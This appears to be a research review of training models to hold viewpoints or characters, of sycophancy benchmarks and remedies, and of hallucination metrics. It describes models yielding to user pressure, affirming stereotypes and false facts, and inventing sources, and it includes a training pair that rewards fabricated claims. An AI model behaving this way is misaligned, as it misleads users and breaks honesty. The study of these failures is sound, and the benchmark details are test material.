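3. It wrote a better-argued reply to the same instruction, from the same side.
4. It wrote a reply from the opposing side, similar in length and in the points it covered.

The posts and their instructions formed a supervised dataset of 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. The two written replies formed preference pairs for DPO, 2,800 for the right and 2,300 for the left. The replies in each pair were meant to be alike in length and content, so the model should learn mainly from the difference in viewpoint.

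Models trained on raw posts also picked up the posts' style. Asked about protectionism, one answered, "i don't think it's necessarily bad. i think it's necessary." After DPO, the replies were structured arguments, but the DPO pairs could teach the model to invent facts. One instruction asks how the model checks its sources. In the preferred right-leaning reply, the model claims to consult the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and in the rejected one it claims to cross-check the *New York Times* and the BBC. The model does neither, so training on this pair rewards an invented fact whichever side the developer prefers.

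Both models moved in the intended direction on two tests. In the first, GPT-4 scored their answers to only five prompts, two of which were identical, from 0 (left) to 20 (right). The second was the Political Compass, a questionnaire that covers many subjects, so the stance carried over to other subjects. Neither test included reworded questions or arguments against the models' answers.

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, trained models to hold stances and then tested them in debate. They used GPT-4o-mini to rate about 30,000 Telegram messages on climate change from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They then fine-tuned five versions of Mixtral, an open model, each on the 725 messages closest to one point on the scale.

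Pairs of models with assigned opinions debated the statement "Climate change is an important issue to address" for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked both models how far they agreed with the statement and with its negation. They kept these questions out of the conversation so that the answers could not influence it. They then fitted a formula to the changes in opinion, which in simplified form is:

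$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,e^{-t/\tau_1}(x_j - x_i) + \beta\,e^{-t/\tau_2}(b - x_i)$$

Here *x_i* is the model's opinion and *x_j* is its partner's. The attractor *b* is the opinion the model drifts towards regardless of its partner's opinion. The constants α and β set the strength of the two pulls, and the exponentials make them fade as the round number *t* grows. The full formula has two more terms, one for a tendency to agree with any statement and one for the influence of the first opinion expressed.

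Suppose a model starts at −2, its partner is at +2, α is 0.1 and β is 0.5. If the attractor is +1.5, the partner moves the model by 0.4 and the attractor moves it by 1.75, so it ends the first round at about 0.15. The partner would appear to have won the argument, although most of the change was a return to the model's default view. If fine-tuning shifts the attractor to −1.5, the same model moves only to −1.35.

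The real results followed this pattern. The attractor was the most important influence for most of the six models, and fine-tuning moved it towards the trained opinion. The fine-tuned Mixtral was the only model with a negative attractor for debaters who started at "strongly disagree". However, its partner's opinion seemed to influence it more than before, so fine-tuning changed the opinion the model returned to but left it open to argument. The experiment covered one topic and one fairly old model, and each debater also had a prompt that set its opinion. The most sceptical version had learned its position partly from misinformation, and that position contradicts the scientific evidence.

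The negated questions also showed that DolphinMixtral, a variant of Mixtral, leaned towards agreeing with both a statement and its opposite on some topics, including the statement that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky. This bias was strong in Llama 3.1 8B and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Researchers could mistake the bias for a stance if every statement in a questionnaire is worded in the same direction.

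### Training from a written description of character

Developers can also start from a description of the character they want. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of a method that large laboratories use but have not fully disclosed. They wrote 11 short "constitutions", each a list of about ten first-person statements. One statement in the humorous character's list is that the character is not afraid to tease gently. Other characters were sarcastic, loving, sycophantic or deliberately harmful, and one, called "flourishing", was meant to tell hard truths and put the good of humanity first.

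The researchers turned the statements into training data in two stages. In the first, a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The student (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) answered the same prompts without seeing the constitution. DPO then used the teacher's answers as the preferred replies and the student's as the rejected ones. Many of the prompts came from a general collection. The researchers wrote others, each meant to bring out a particular statement, and had another model write more like them.

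In the second stage, the partly trained student wrote about itself. It answered ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, 1,000 times each. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tuned the student on all 12,000 texts, hoping to fill in details of the character that the constitution left out. The texts added some unplanned details. For example, the relaxed version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles.

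To test how well models stayed in character, Maiya and colleagues added one of eight instructions to each of 500 new prompts, telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each reply. Characters set by a system prompt often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant, while the fully trained ones were the easiest to recognise on average. A third method, activation steering, changes the model's internal activations while it writes. It maintained the characters well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the steered replies were sometimes exaggerated or incoherent.

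A second test began with a reply by the original, untrained model. The user then said, "Tell me more," and the trained model continued. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for the second reply, averaged over all characters.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference pairs and self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

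The self-written texts clearly helped the models recover their character after an out-of-character reply. But a classifier can recognise a sarcastic model by its tone, even if the model has just reversed its position on vaccines. The test also doesn't measure resistance to argument. One of the characters always agrees with the user, so a model that holds to it more firmly gives up its other views more readily.

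A separate test suggests that the choice of character affects how easily a model yields. Maiya and colleagues told the models to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had a judge identify the chosen trait from the reply. Repeating this 25,000 times with about 150 traits gave each trait a score. The flourishing character moved further towards ethics and away from sycophancy than the loving one did.

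Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, except with the harmful character. But Qwen became less truthful on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, even though one of the characters it was trained on is described as candid. Its score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 per cent with the flourishing character and to 47.4 with the loving one, and both drops are several times the standard error. Llama's score fell by three points with the flourishing character, and Gemma's rose slightly. All three models are small, and larger ones may give different results.

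### Even-handedness as a trained viewpoint

The large laboratories mostly aim for general assistants that take no side on contested political questions. This is also a policy about viewpoints, because someone has to decide which questions are contested and what a balanced answer includes. Anthropic first used character training on Claude 3, and *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits the company has trained for since early 2024. One is trying to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that are closer to these traits, and it repeats the policy in Claude's system prompt for every conversation on its own site.

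Anthropic measures the result with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same kind of request, such as one for a persuasive essay, written from opposite political sides. A grader checks whether the two replies match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.

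| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives similar scores for two later models, 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These figures don't isolate the effect of training. In the 2025 comparison, Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models tested. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two graders agreed on 92 per cent of pairs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, their results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful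 and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that includes mild pressure. The test has five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. For example, one user asks what role the border plays in security, and another says the country is being invaded. A grader checks the answers for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own and amplifying the user's slant.

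OpenAI's models stayed close to the company's standard on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially those with liberal wording. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it trained for this. Both laboratories score only the first reply to a single prompt, so a model could pass and still take sides once a user pressed it for its opinion. Anthropic introduced a multi-turn test of election integrity for Claude Opus 5, but it measures this separately from even-handedness.

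People disagree about which viewpoint a model should hold. Fortune (2025) reports that President Trump signed an order in July 2025 that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", and names diversity initiatives as a threat. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes this as pressure to favour conservative beliefs under the guise of neutrality. Stanford Graduate School of Business summarises a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, which found that people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. If a developer's prompt can shift a model's slant so easily, a user's prompt may be able to as well.

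### When the user simply insists

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON-Bench, which measures how soon and how often a model changes its position under pressure from a user. In its debate test, the researchers assign the model one side of a question, such as whether hydroelectricity is sustainable. The user then replies four times with the same message, disagreeing and asking for the model's thoughts. The message contains no argument that would justify a change of position.

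GPT-4o judges whether each of the model's five replies still supports the assigned side. "Turn of Flip" is the average number of replies before the first one that doesn't, so 5 means the model never gave way. "Number of Flip" is the average number of times the model switches, with a maximum of 4. Two other tests use questions that assume a stereotype or a false fact, which the model should challenge. In these tests, the user offers anecdotes, says that many others agree and, for the stereotypes, cites supposed studies.

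| Model | Debate: turn of flip | Debate: number of flips | Stereotypes: turn of flip | False facts: turn of flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 2.63 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 1.94 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.85 | 0.08 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
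| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

In the debate test, the small models shifted from their assigned positions much more than the large ones, which hardly shifted. Qwen2.5 7B also went back and forth, switching sides more than twice in five replies. Qwen2.5 72B almost never abandoned an assigned position, but it kept objecting to a stereotype for little more than one reply. Holding a side assigned by the prompt seems to be easier than objecting without being told to.

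A model can also score low on the last two tests because it never objected. To find out whether such models lacked the relevant knowledge, Hong and colleagues took questions containing a false assumption that a model had missed and asked that model directly whether the assumption was true. The models correctly answered no in 51 to 75 per cent of cases. This suggests that they often had the knowledge, although they may have failed to detect the assumption rather than detected it and gone along with it.

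Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for chat makes models more sycophantic, but the debate results support this mainly for the smallest models. Among replies that began on the assigned side, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B still held that side on the next turn 94 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the chat version. For Qwen2.5 72B, the chat version did better, at 100 per cent compared with 89 per cent for the base version. The base models also tended to repeat the same text from the second turn onwards, which makes a model look firm.

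Prompts made a large difference to small models. When Hong and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B reason as a third person called Andrew, its debate score rose from 0.83 to 4.02. A direct instruction to avoid sycophancy raised the score only to 1.32, so distance from the conversation apparently helped more. On the stereotype questions, the direct instruction helped more.

The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *No Matter Who You Are* applied it to a new method for steering models away from sycophancy. But the benchmark's debate test doesn't suit every model. The judge can call a reply "neutral", which Hong and colleagues count as a failure to hold the assigned side, so an assistant trained to be even-handed might lose points for doing what its developer intended.

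Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven models in long conversations with repeated falsehoods and increasingly argumentative prompts. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least (University of Arizona News, 2026). All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which the researchers take as a sign that more training data on a subject protects models better. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the team calls "reverberation". SYCON-Bench would record this as a high number of flips.

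The study ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most persuadable model, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably, so its rank may be a poor measure of how easily it is persuaded. The study took three years and its newest model dates from early 2025, so its results describe older systems. Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when they had a second chance, which is useful but also involves changing an answer after the user questions it.

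### When should a model change its mind?

Holding a viewpoint under pressure is good only if the user has given no good reason to change it. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) tested models with arguments instead of bare disagreement. Kaur had four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2, rate the 62 statements of the Political Compass from −2 to 2, then gave them an argument for or against each statement and had them rate it again. Opposing arguments changed the ratings by an average of 0.96 to 1.44 points, and supporting arguments changed them by 0.53 to 0.98.

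Kaur interprets the changes as a sign of sycophancy, but some of the movement seems to reflect instability. Arguments against the statements changed Mistral's ratings by 1.43 points on average, yet its average rating fell by only 0.24, from −0.30 to −0.54. If both figures describe the same runs, about 40 per cent of the movement was towards agreement, even though the arguments opposed the statements. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved by 1.06 points on average and its average rating fell by 0.92, so most of its movement was in the direction of the arguments.

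Following an argument isn't necessarily sycophantic either. GPT-4 wrote the arguments and Kaur checked their quality, so some may have been good enough to justify a change of position. In a further experiment, the models' tendency to move towards an argument depended on its strength, which should not have mattered if they were only trying to please the user. The models were also rigid about some statements, which Kaur attributes to safety training. One was a claim of racial superiority, on which few people would want a model to be open to persuasion.

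A test needs to include both users who give the model good reason to change its position and users who don't, so that it can separate good firmness from stubbornness. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) criticise SYCON-Bench and similar tests for counting justified changes as failures, and use separate rules for the two cases. In their example, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. The next table shows how three imaginary models would respond to two possible continuations of this conversation.

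| The user's next move | Never yields | Always yields | Weighs reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I need you to take my side" | Holds | Changes | Holds |
| Produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it | Holds | Changes | Changes |
| Rate of change with evidence, minus rate without | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The subtraction in the last row gives both bad models a score of zero. If the test used only the first continuation, the stubborn model would get a perfect score, and if it used only the second, the model with no convictions would.

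Pulipaka and colleagues built 500 scenarios, 390 to test for sycophancy and 110 to test how well a model responds to the user's feelings. A simulated user talks to the model for five exchanges, adapting to its replies, and a judge scores the whole conversation. Grok 4.6, the best of eight models from 2026, showed at least one sycophantic fault in 26.2 per cent of the sycophancy scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst, did so in 64.4 per cent. The most common fault was giving way to pressure without new evidence, which happened in a third of conversations on average. About 94 per cent of the faults the judge cited came after the first reply, so a single-turn test would miss them.

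These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario, and when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, they kept that one. This makes the test harder for all eight models, especially DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

No model broke the rule about updating on evidence. This may be because current models yield too easily and are almost never stubborn, but the scoring may also miss stubbornness. The judge first looks for the sentence that most favours the user's side, then assesses how much the reply depends on it. A model that ignored a verified confession might produce no such sentence and pass. Until a test catches a model that ignores new evidence, this result only weakly supports the claim that none do.

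Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy. Sycophantic faults fell in all eight models, from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But the responses became colder, with Gemini ignoring or misrepresenting the user's feelings in 41.8 per cent of the scenarios designed to test this, up from 5.5 per cent. (Conversely, training a model for warmth can make it less accurate.) A longer prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth cut Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9 per cent with almost no coldness, though the researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules.

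What counts as a good reason to change position also depends on why the model holds it. A factual answer should change when the user supplies better evidence. A debating partner with an assigned side should usually keep defending it, even against strong objections, because the user asked for an opponent. An even-handed assistant may find an argument about abortion persuasive, but it should still keep to its policy of not taking sides. Evaluators have to specify which of these behaviors they expect before they can count a change as a failure.

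### Training a model to resist and to accept persuasion

A new prompt can undo an old one, so researchers have looked for remedies in training. Hong and colleagues mention several earlier remedies, including extra synthetic data, fine-tuning only selected parts of the model, and a penalty based on signs of sycophancy in its activations.

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt includes the user's opinion. The model first answers a neutral question. A program then adds an opinion to the question, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give its original answer to this second prompt. For example, if the model answers "no" when asked whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the second prompt adds "I'm fairly sure it is", and the model learns to answer "no" again. Nobody has to label the right answer, because the model's first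 answer is the training target. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with one that matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts. Both methods reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash by about the same amount.

The method works equally well on a wrong answer. If the model's original answer is that the wall is visible, training will teach it to resist a user who correctly says it isn't. The method also depends on correctly deciding which additions are irrelevant. If the added text contained a photograph's caption or a published measurement instead of an opinion, the same loss would train the model to ignore evidence.

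Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to avoid this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had pairs of models discuss questions with known answers and explored several ways each discussion could continue. In each preference pair, the preferred reply led towards the right answer and the rejected reply led away from it. Sometimes the better reply was to resist persuasion and sometimes it was to accept it, so the model couldn't do well by always doing one or the other.

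Models trained on only one of the two skills did poorly on the other, as expected from the table of imaginary models. Balanced training made models better at resisting misinformation and gave the best results when a test mixed good and bad persuasion. It also helped a stronger model more reliably improve a weaker one's performance when the two discussed a question. Without this training, the result could depend on which model spoke first.

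This method takes its labels from known answers, but a question such as whether to tax carbon has no known answer. To train a political stance the same way, a developer would have to label how much each argument should change the model's position, and those labels would reflect the developer's own politics.

Pulipaka and colleagues think no training remedy is established yet, even for factual questions. They cite two studies from 2026 in which models became sycophantic after training on data that looked harmless. Blank and colleagues found this with preference pairs, and Engels and Nanda found it with supervised fine-tuning on filtered examples. Removing flattering replies from a dataset therefore does not guarantee that a model will hold its position. Pulipaka and colleagues also advise against using their own judge as a training reward, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's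 interpretation of the ten rules.

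## How are invented facts measured?

Most current tests split a reply into single claims, check each claim against a source, and report the share that fails. The result depends heavily on what the test asks the model to do. Models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family failed on as few as about 1 per cent of claims in one test of long answers, but GPT-5 failed on 91 per cent in another test, which asked research questions and required citations. The result also depends on how the test scores a model that declines to answer, because a model can avoid errors by saying very little.

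### Checking a reply against a given text

*Q²* (2021) describes a way to check a reply against a source passage without a human-written reply for comparison. The method, pronounced "Q-squared", turns the reply into questions and looks for the answers in the passage. The surfing wizard's claim that suitable waves occur mainly in the Pacific would go through four steps:

1. A program picks out a name or noun phrase from the reply, here "the Pacific".
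2. A language model writes a question that the phrase answers, such as "Where do suitable waves mainly occur?"
3. A second model answers the question from the passage alone, which gives "the ocean".
4. The program compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1. If they differ, an NLI classifier decides whether the passage's answer entails the reply's answer (1) or contradicts it (0). If the classifier's verdict is neutral, the score depends on how many words the answers share.

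"The ocean" does not entail "the Pacific", and the two share no content words, so this question scores 0. The reply's score is the average over all its questions.

Because the method compares answers instead of whole sentences, it should score paraphrases more fairly than a count of shared words would. It did well against rival measures on replies from two Wizard of Wikipedia systems, and on TopicalChat and Dialogue NLI. But it checks phrases, so an error elsewhere in the sentence could go undetected. For example, if a reply said that surfers never ride the forward face of a wave, the program might ask what surfers never ride, and the second model might still answer "the forward face".

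The researchers wanted to separate small talk, persona and factual content in later work, and to check each against its own source of truth. A chat model with a surfer persona needs this separation because "I surf every weekend" should match the persona, while a remark about the Pacific should match the passage.

Human raters need a definition of support too. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) provides one, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*." Replies in conversation seldom make sense alone, so the definition applies to the reply after the missing context is filled in. For example, "Mostly there, yes" might become "Suitable waves occur mostly in the Pacific."

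Raters first decide whether they can understand everything the reply conveys in its context. If they can, they judge whether the source supports all of it. Without the first step, two raters could disagree about support only because they interpreted a word like "there" differently.

Automatic judges can also use people's verdicts as a guide. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, an LLM judge from Vectara that uses a pool of fabrications labelled by people. Vectara has ranked models by hallucination rate since 2023. It first used a trained detector, then switched to FaithJudge because of the limits of existing detectors. FaithDial's critic, for example, missed most of the fabrications that people found in the retrained models. The new ranking covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, all based on supplied material, so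 a good position on it is weak evidence of what a model invents when it has no document.

### Checking single claims against the world

Without a supplied text, the checker has to find its own evidence. FActScore, a 2023 method by Min and colleagues, splits a long reply into "atomic" claims, each containing one piece of information, and looks each one up in a reference source such as Wikipedia. The reply's score is the share of claims that the source supports:

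$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y}\mathbf{1}\bigl[a \text{ is supported}\bigr]$$

Here *A_y* is the set of claims in reply *y*.

An encyclopedia doesn't cover everything, so later checkers search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common one, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). A model extracts the claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

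SAFE uses only the snippets Google displays, not the full pages. It can therefore reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet sounds similar. Fan and colleagues think it works well for encyclopedia facts but poorly for specialist ones.

The score would have a problem even if the checker were perfect. Suppose a user asks who Duke Kahanamoku was, and a model makes five claims: he was born in Honolulu, won Olympic gold in the 100 metres freestyle in 1912, gave surfing displays in Australia, won a surfing medal at the 1924 Games, and became governor of Hawaii. The last two are false. The table compares this reply with three others.

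| Reply | Supported claims | Share supported | F1 with a target of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five claims above | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0.60 |
| "He was born in Honolulu." | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.33 |
| "There's so much to say about Duke!" | None made | No score | 0 |
| A longer reply with ten claims | 5 of 10 | 50% | 0.67 |

On the share supported, the one-line reply wins easily. The evasive reply has no score at all, and an average that leaves such replies out lets a model skip every difficult question. The last column shows a correction from Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE:

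$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

*P* is the share of claims supported, *S* is the number supported, and *K* is the number of true facts a user is assumed to want. The correction ranks the evasive and one-line replies below the five-claim reply, but it also ranks the ten-claim reply first, even though that reply has five false claims and the five-claim reply has two. Choosing *K* therefore partly means deciding how many errors a user should tolerate to get more information.

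### Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately

With short factual questions, developers don't have to split responses into claims and count them. Tests such as SimpleQA grade each response as correct, wrong or not attempted, and developers can combine the three counts in several ways. Here are three imaginary models, each answering 100 questions.

| | Usually guesses | Abstains when unsure | Knows most answers |
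|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong | 50 | 10 | 9 |
| Abstained | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 45% | 40% | 90% |
| Correct when it answers | 47% | 80% | 91% |
| Wrong share of all responses that weren't correct | 91% | 17% | 90% |
| Correct minus wrong | −5 | 30 | 81 |

As Kalai and colleagues warn, accuracy alone rewards the guesser, although it gives five times as many wrong answers as the cautious model.

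The third measure in the table is the "hallucination rate" of AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects including law, health and software engineering. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 knew more than its peers on this test, but it also answered wrongly more often and admitted ignorance less often. The rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users will often receive false answers. The knowledgeable model in the table scores 90 per cent even though only 9 of its 100 responses are wrong.

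Subtracting points for wrong answers combines knowledge and caution in one number. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ, then a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, as in the last row of the table, the model should answer when its confidence is above 50 per cent. With λ = 3, the threshold is 75 per cent. The higher threshold might suit a medical service, and the lower one a pub quiz.

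Web search has made some of these tests too easy. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 answers 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly when it reasons before answering and has web search. About 3 per cent of the test's reference answers are thought to be faulty, so there is almost no room for improvement.

A test can also ask about things that don't exist, so any confident answer is invented. These questions are easy to write, but they may make models look more careful than they are. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 questions about artworks and papers, some made up and some real but obscure, using the same wording for both. Models abstained more often on the made-up items and had more trouble with the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a real but little-known painting leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. If so, a model can score well on questions about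 made-up items and still invent details about obscure real ones.

The form of the question also matters. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) reports on a study of health chatbots, tested in February 2025, in which experts rated 32 per cent of answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, compared with 7 per cent for closed ones. The researchers also asked each chatbot for ten scientific references, and in 25 attempts no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. Although these chatbots are now old, the gap between the two kinds of question is still a reason to doubt that a short-answer score predicts how a model will behave in conversation.

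### Conversations of several turns

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test longer, open-ended exchanges. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, for a total of three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

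The checker has to read those sources, so for each claim it can search up to five times, open web pages and PDFs, and select the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then decides whether the reference exists and whether its content supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. In one example, a reply passed the first check because it cited the real SimpleQA paper, but failed the second because it described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the test's answers are meant to stay the same over time.

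The table gives the percentage of claims that failed, averaged over the three turns. For programming, where replies rarely cite anything, it gives the percentage of replies that contain an invented package, import or function.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
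| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |

Web search halved Claude's average and lowered GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but with search GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

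Search eliminated most invented references. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent, but the share with content the source did not support fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent. For Claude, unsupported content fell from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read.

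A true claim fails HalluHard's check if its citation is wrong, and might fail if its evidence lies outside the 1,500 words that the checker selected. The checker also extracts only claims that come with a reference, so it doesn't count invented facts without one. A model could lower its failure rate by citing sources only for the claims it was sure of. Leaving out uncited claims is a serious gap when testing a chat model, since people rarely ask for footnotes in casual conversation and a claim like "I have a favourite cove" would never have one.

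The rate also doesn't account for how much a model writes. Fan and colleagues check at most five random claims from each reply, and argue that this keeps models comparable. The limit stops long replies from dominating the average, but a reply with a single correct claim, such as "He was born in Honolulu", would still get a perfect score. In the legal results, Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate fell slightly, from 46.2 to 44.8 per cent, when it went from low to high reasoning effort. But the number of claims in the sample rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so there were roughly 100 more failed claims.

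In the domains that required citations, failure rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each new reply takes the whole conversation as input. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in the first turn reappeared later, so some errors carry over. But most did not reappear in the same form, and follow-up questions may also have been harder than the opening ones. A stronger test would be to correct the first reply in half of the conversations, then ask the same follow-up in all of them. In programming, the failure rate fell over the conversation, probably because users moved from "build this" to "fix this function", which left less room for invention.

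These results date from February 2026, and the developers have since released newer models. *HalluWorld* (2026), published in May, tests some of them. It checks models' answers against artificial worlds, where researchers know exactly what is true. On its hardest grid-based tasks, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had the lowest average hallucination rate at 15.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 with thinking had 17.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking 17.8 per cent. The researchers chose these tasks because at least five models failed on them at least 20 per cent of the time, so the rates are much higher than on a typical task. But the results give no sign that newer models have solved the problem.

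Developers also publish their own rates, which can be hard to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. During launch day, the published hallucination rate for Astra changed from 4.2 to 2 per cent, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance, and it later changed the figure again. Astra fabricated about a third as often as Sol according to the first pair of numbers, and about a fifth as often according to the second. Neither pair is comparable with HalluHard's 30 per cent, which comes from a different test.

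### Do automatic checkers agree with people?

To test the HalluHard checker, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students judge more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. This took the students around ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers first. They agreed on 92.5 per cent of verdicts about content. The HalluHard checker matched their joint verdict 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.9 per cent for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8 per cent for SAFE. On whether a reference was correct, all three automatic checkers scored between 94 and 98 per cent.

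Reading full texts does seem to help, but the sample is small. The HalluHard checker's three-point lead over the OpenAI model is about four claims, and with 120 claims each percentage is uncertain by roughly six points. Simple agreement can also overstate a checker's accuracy when most claims fail. On research questions, the content of Claude Opus 4.5's replies without search failed 83.9 per cent of the time. If the students had judged those replies, a program that marked every claim as failed would have agreed with them about as often as these checkers did. A kappa score would have corrected for this. The HalluHard checker's clearer advantage is its price, since it costs about a third as much as the OpenAI model and takes a similar time to run.

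### User ratings as labels

Two studies from 2026 suggest that developers should not treat a high user rating as a sign that a chatbot's answer was right, even though users supply far more ratings than any research team could. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). One reason they give is that a conversational answer seems tailored to the question. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm tone made users more likely to agree with incorrect answers.

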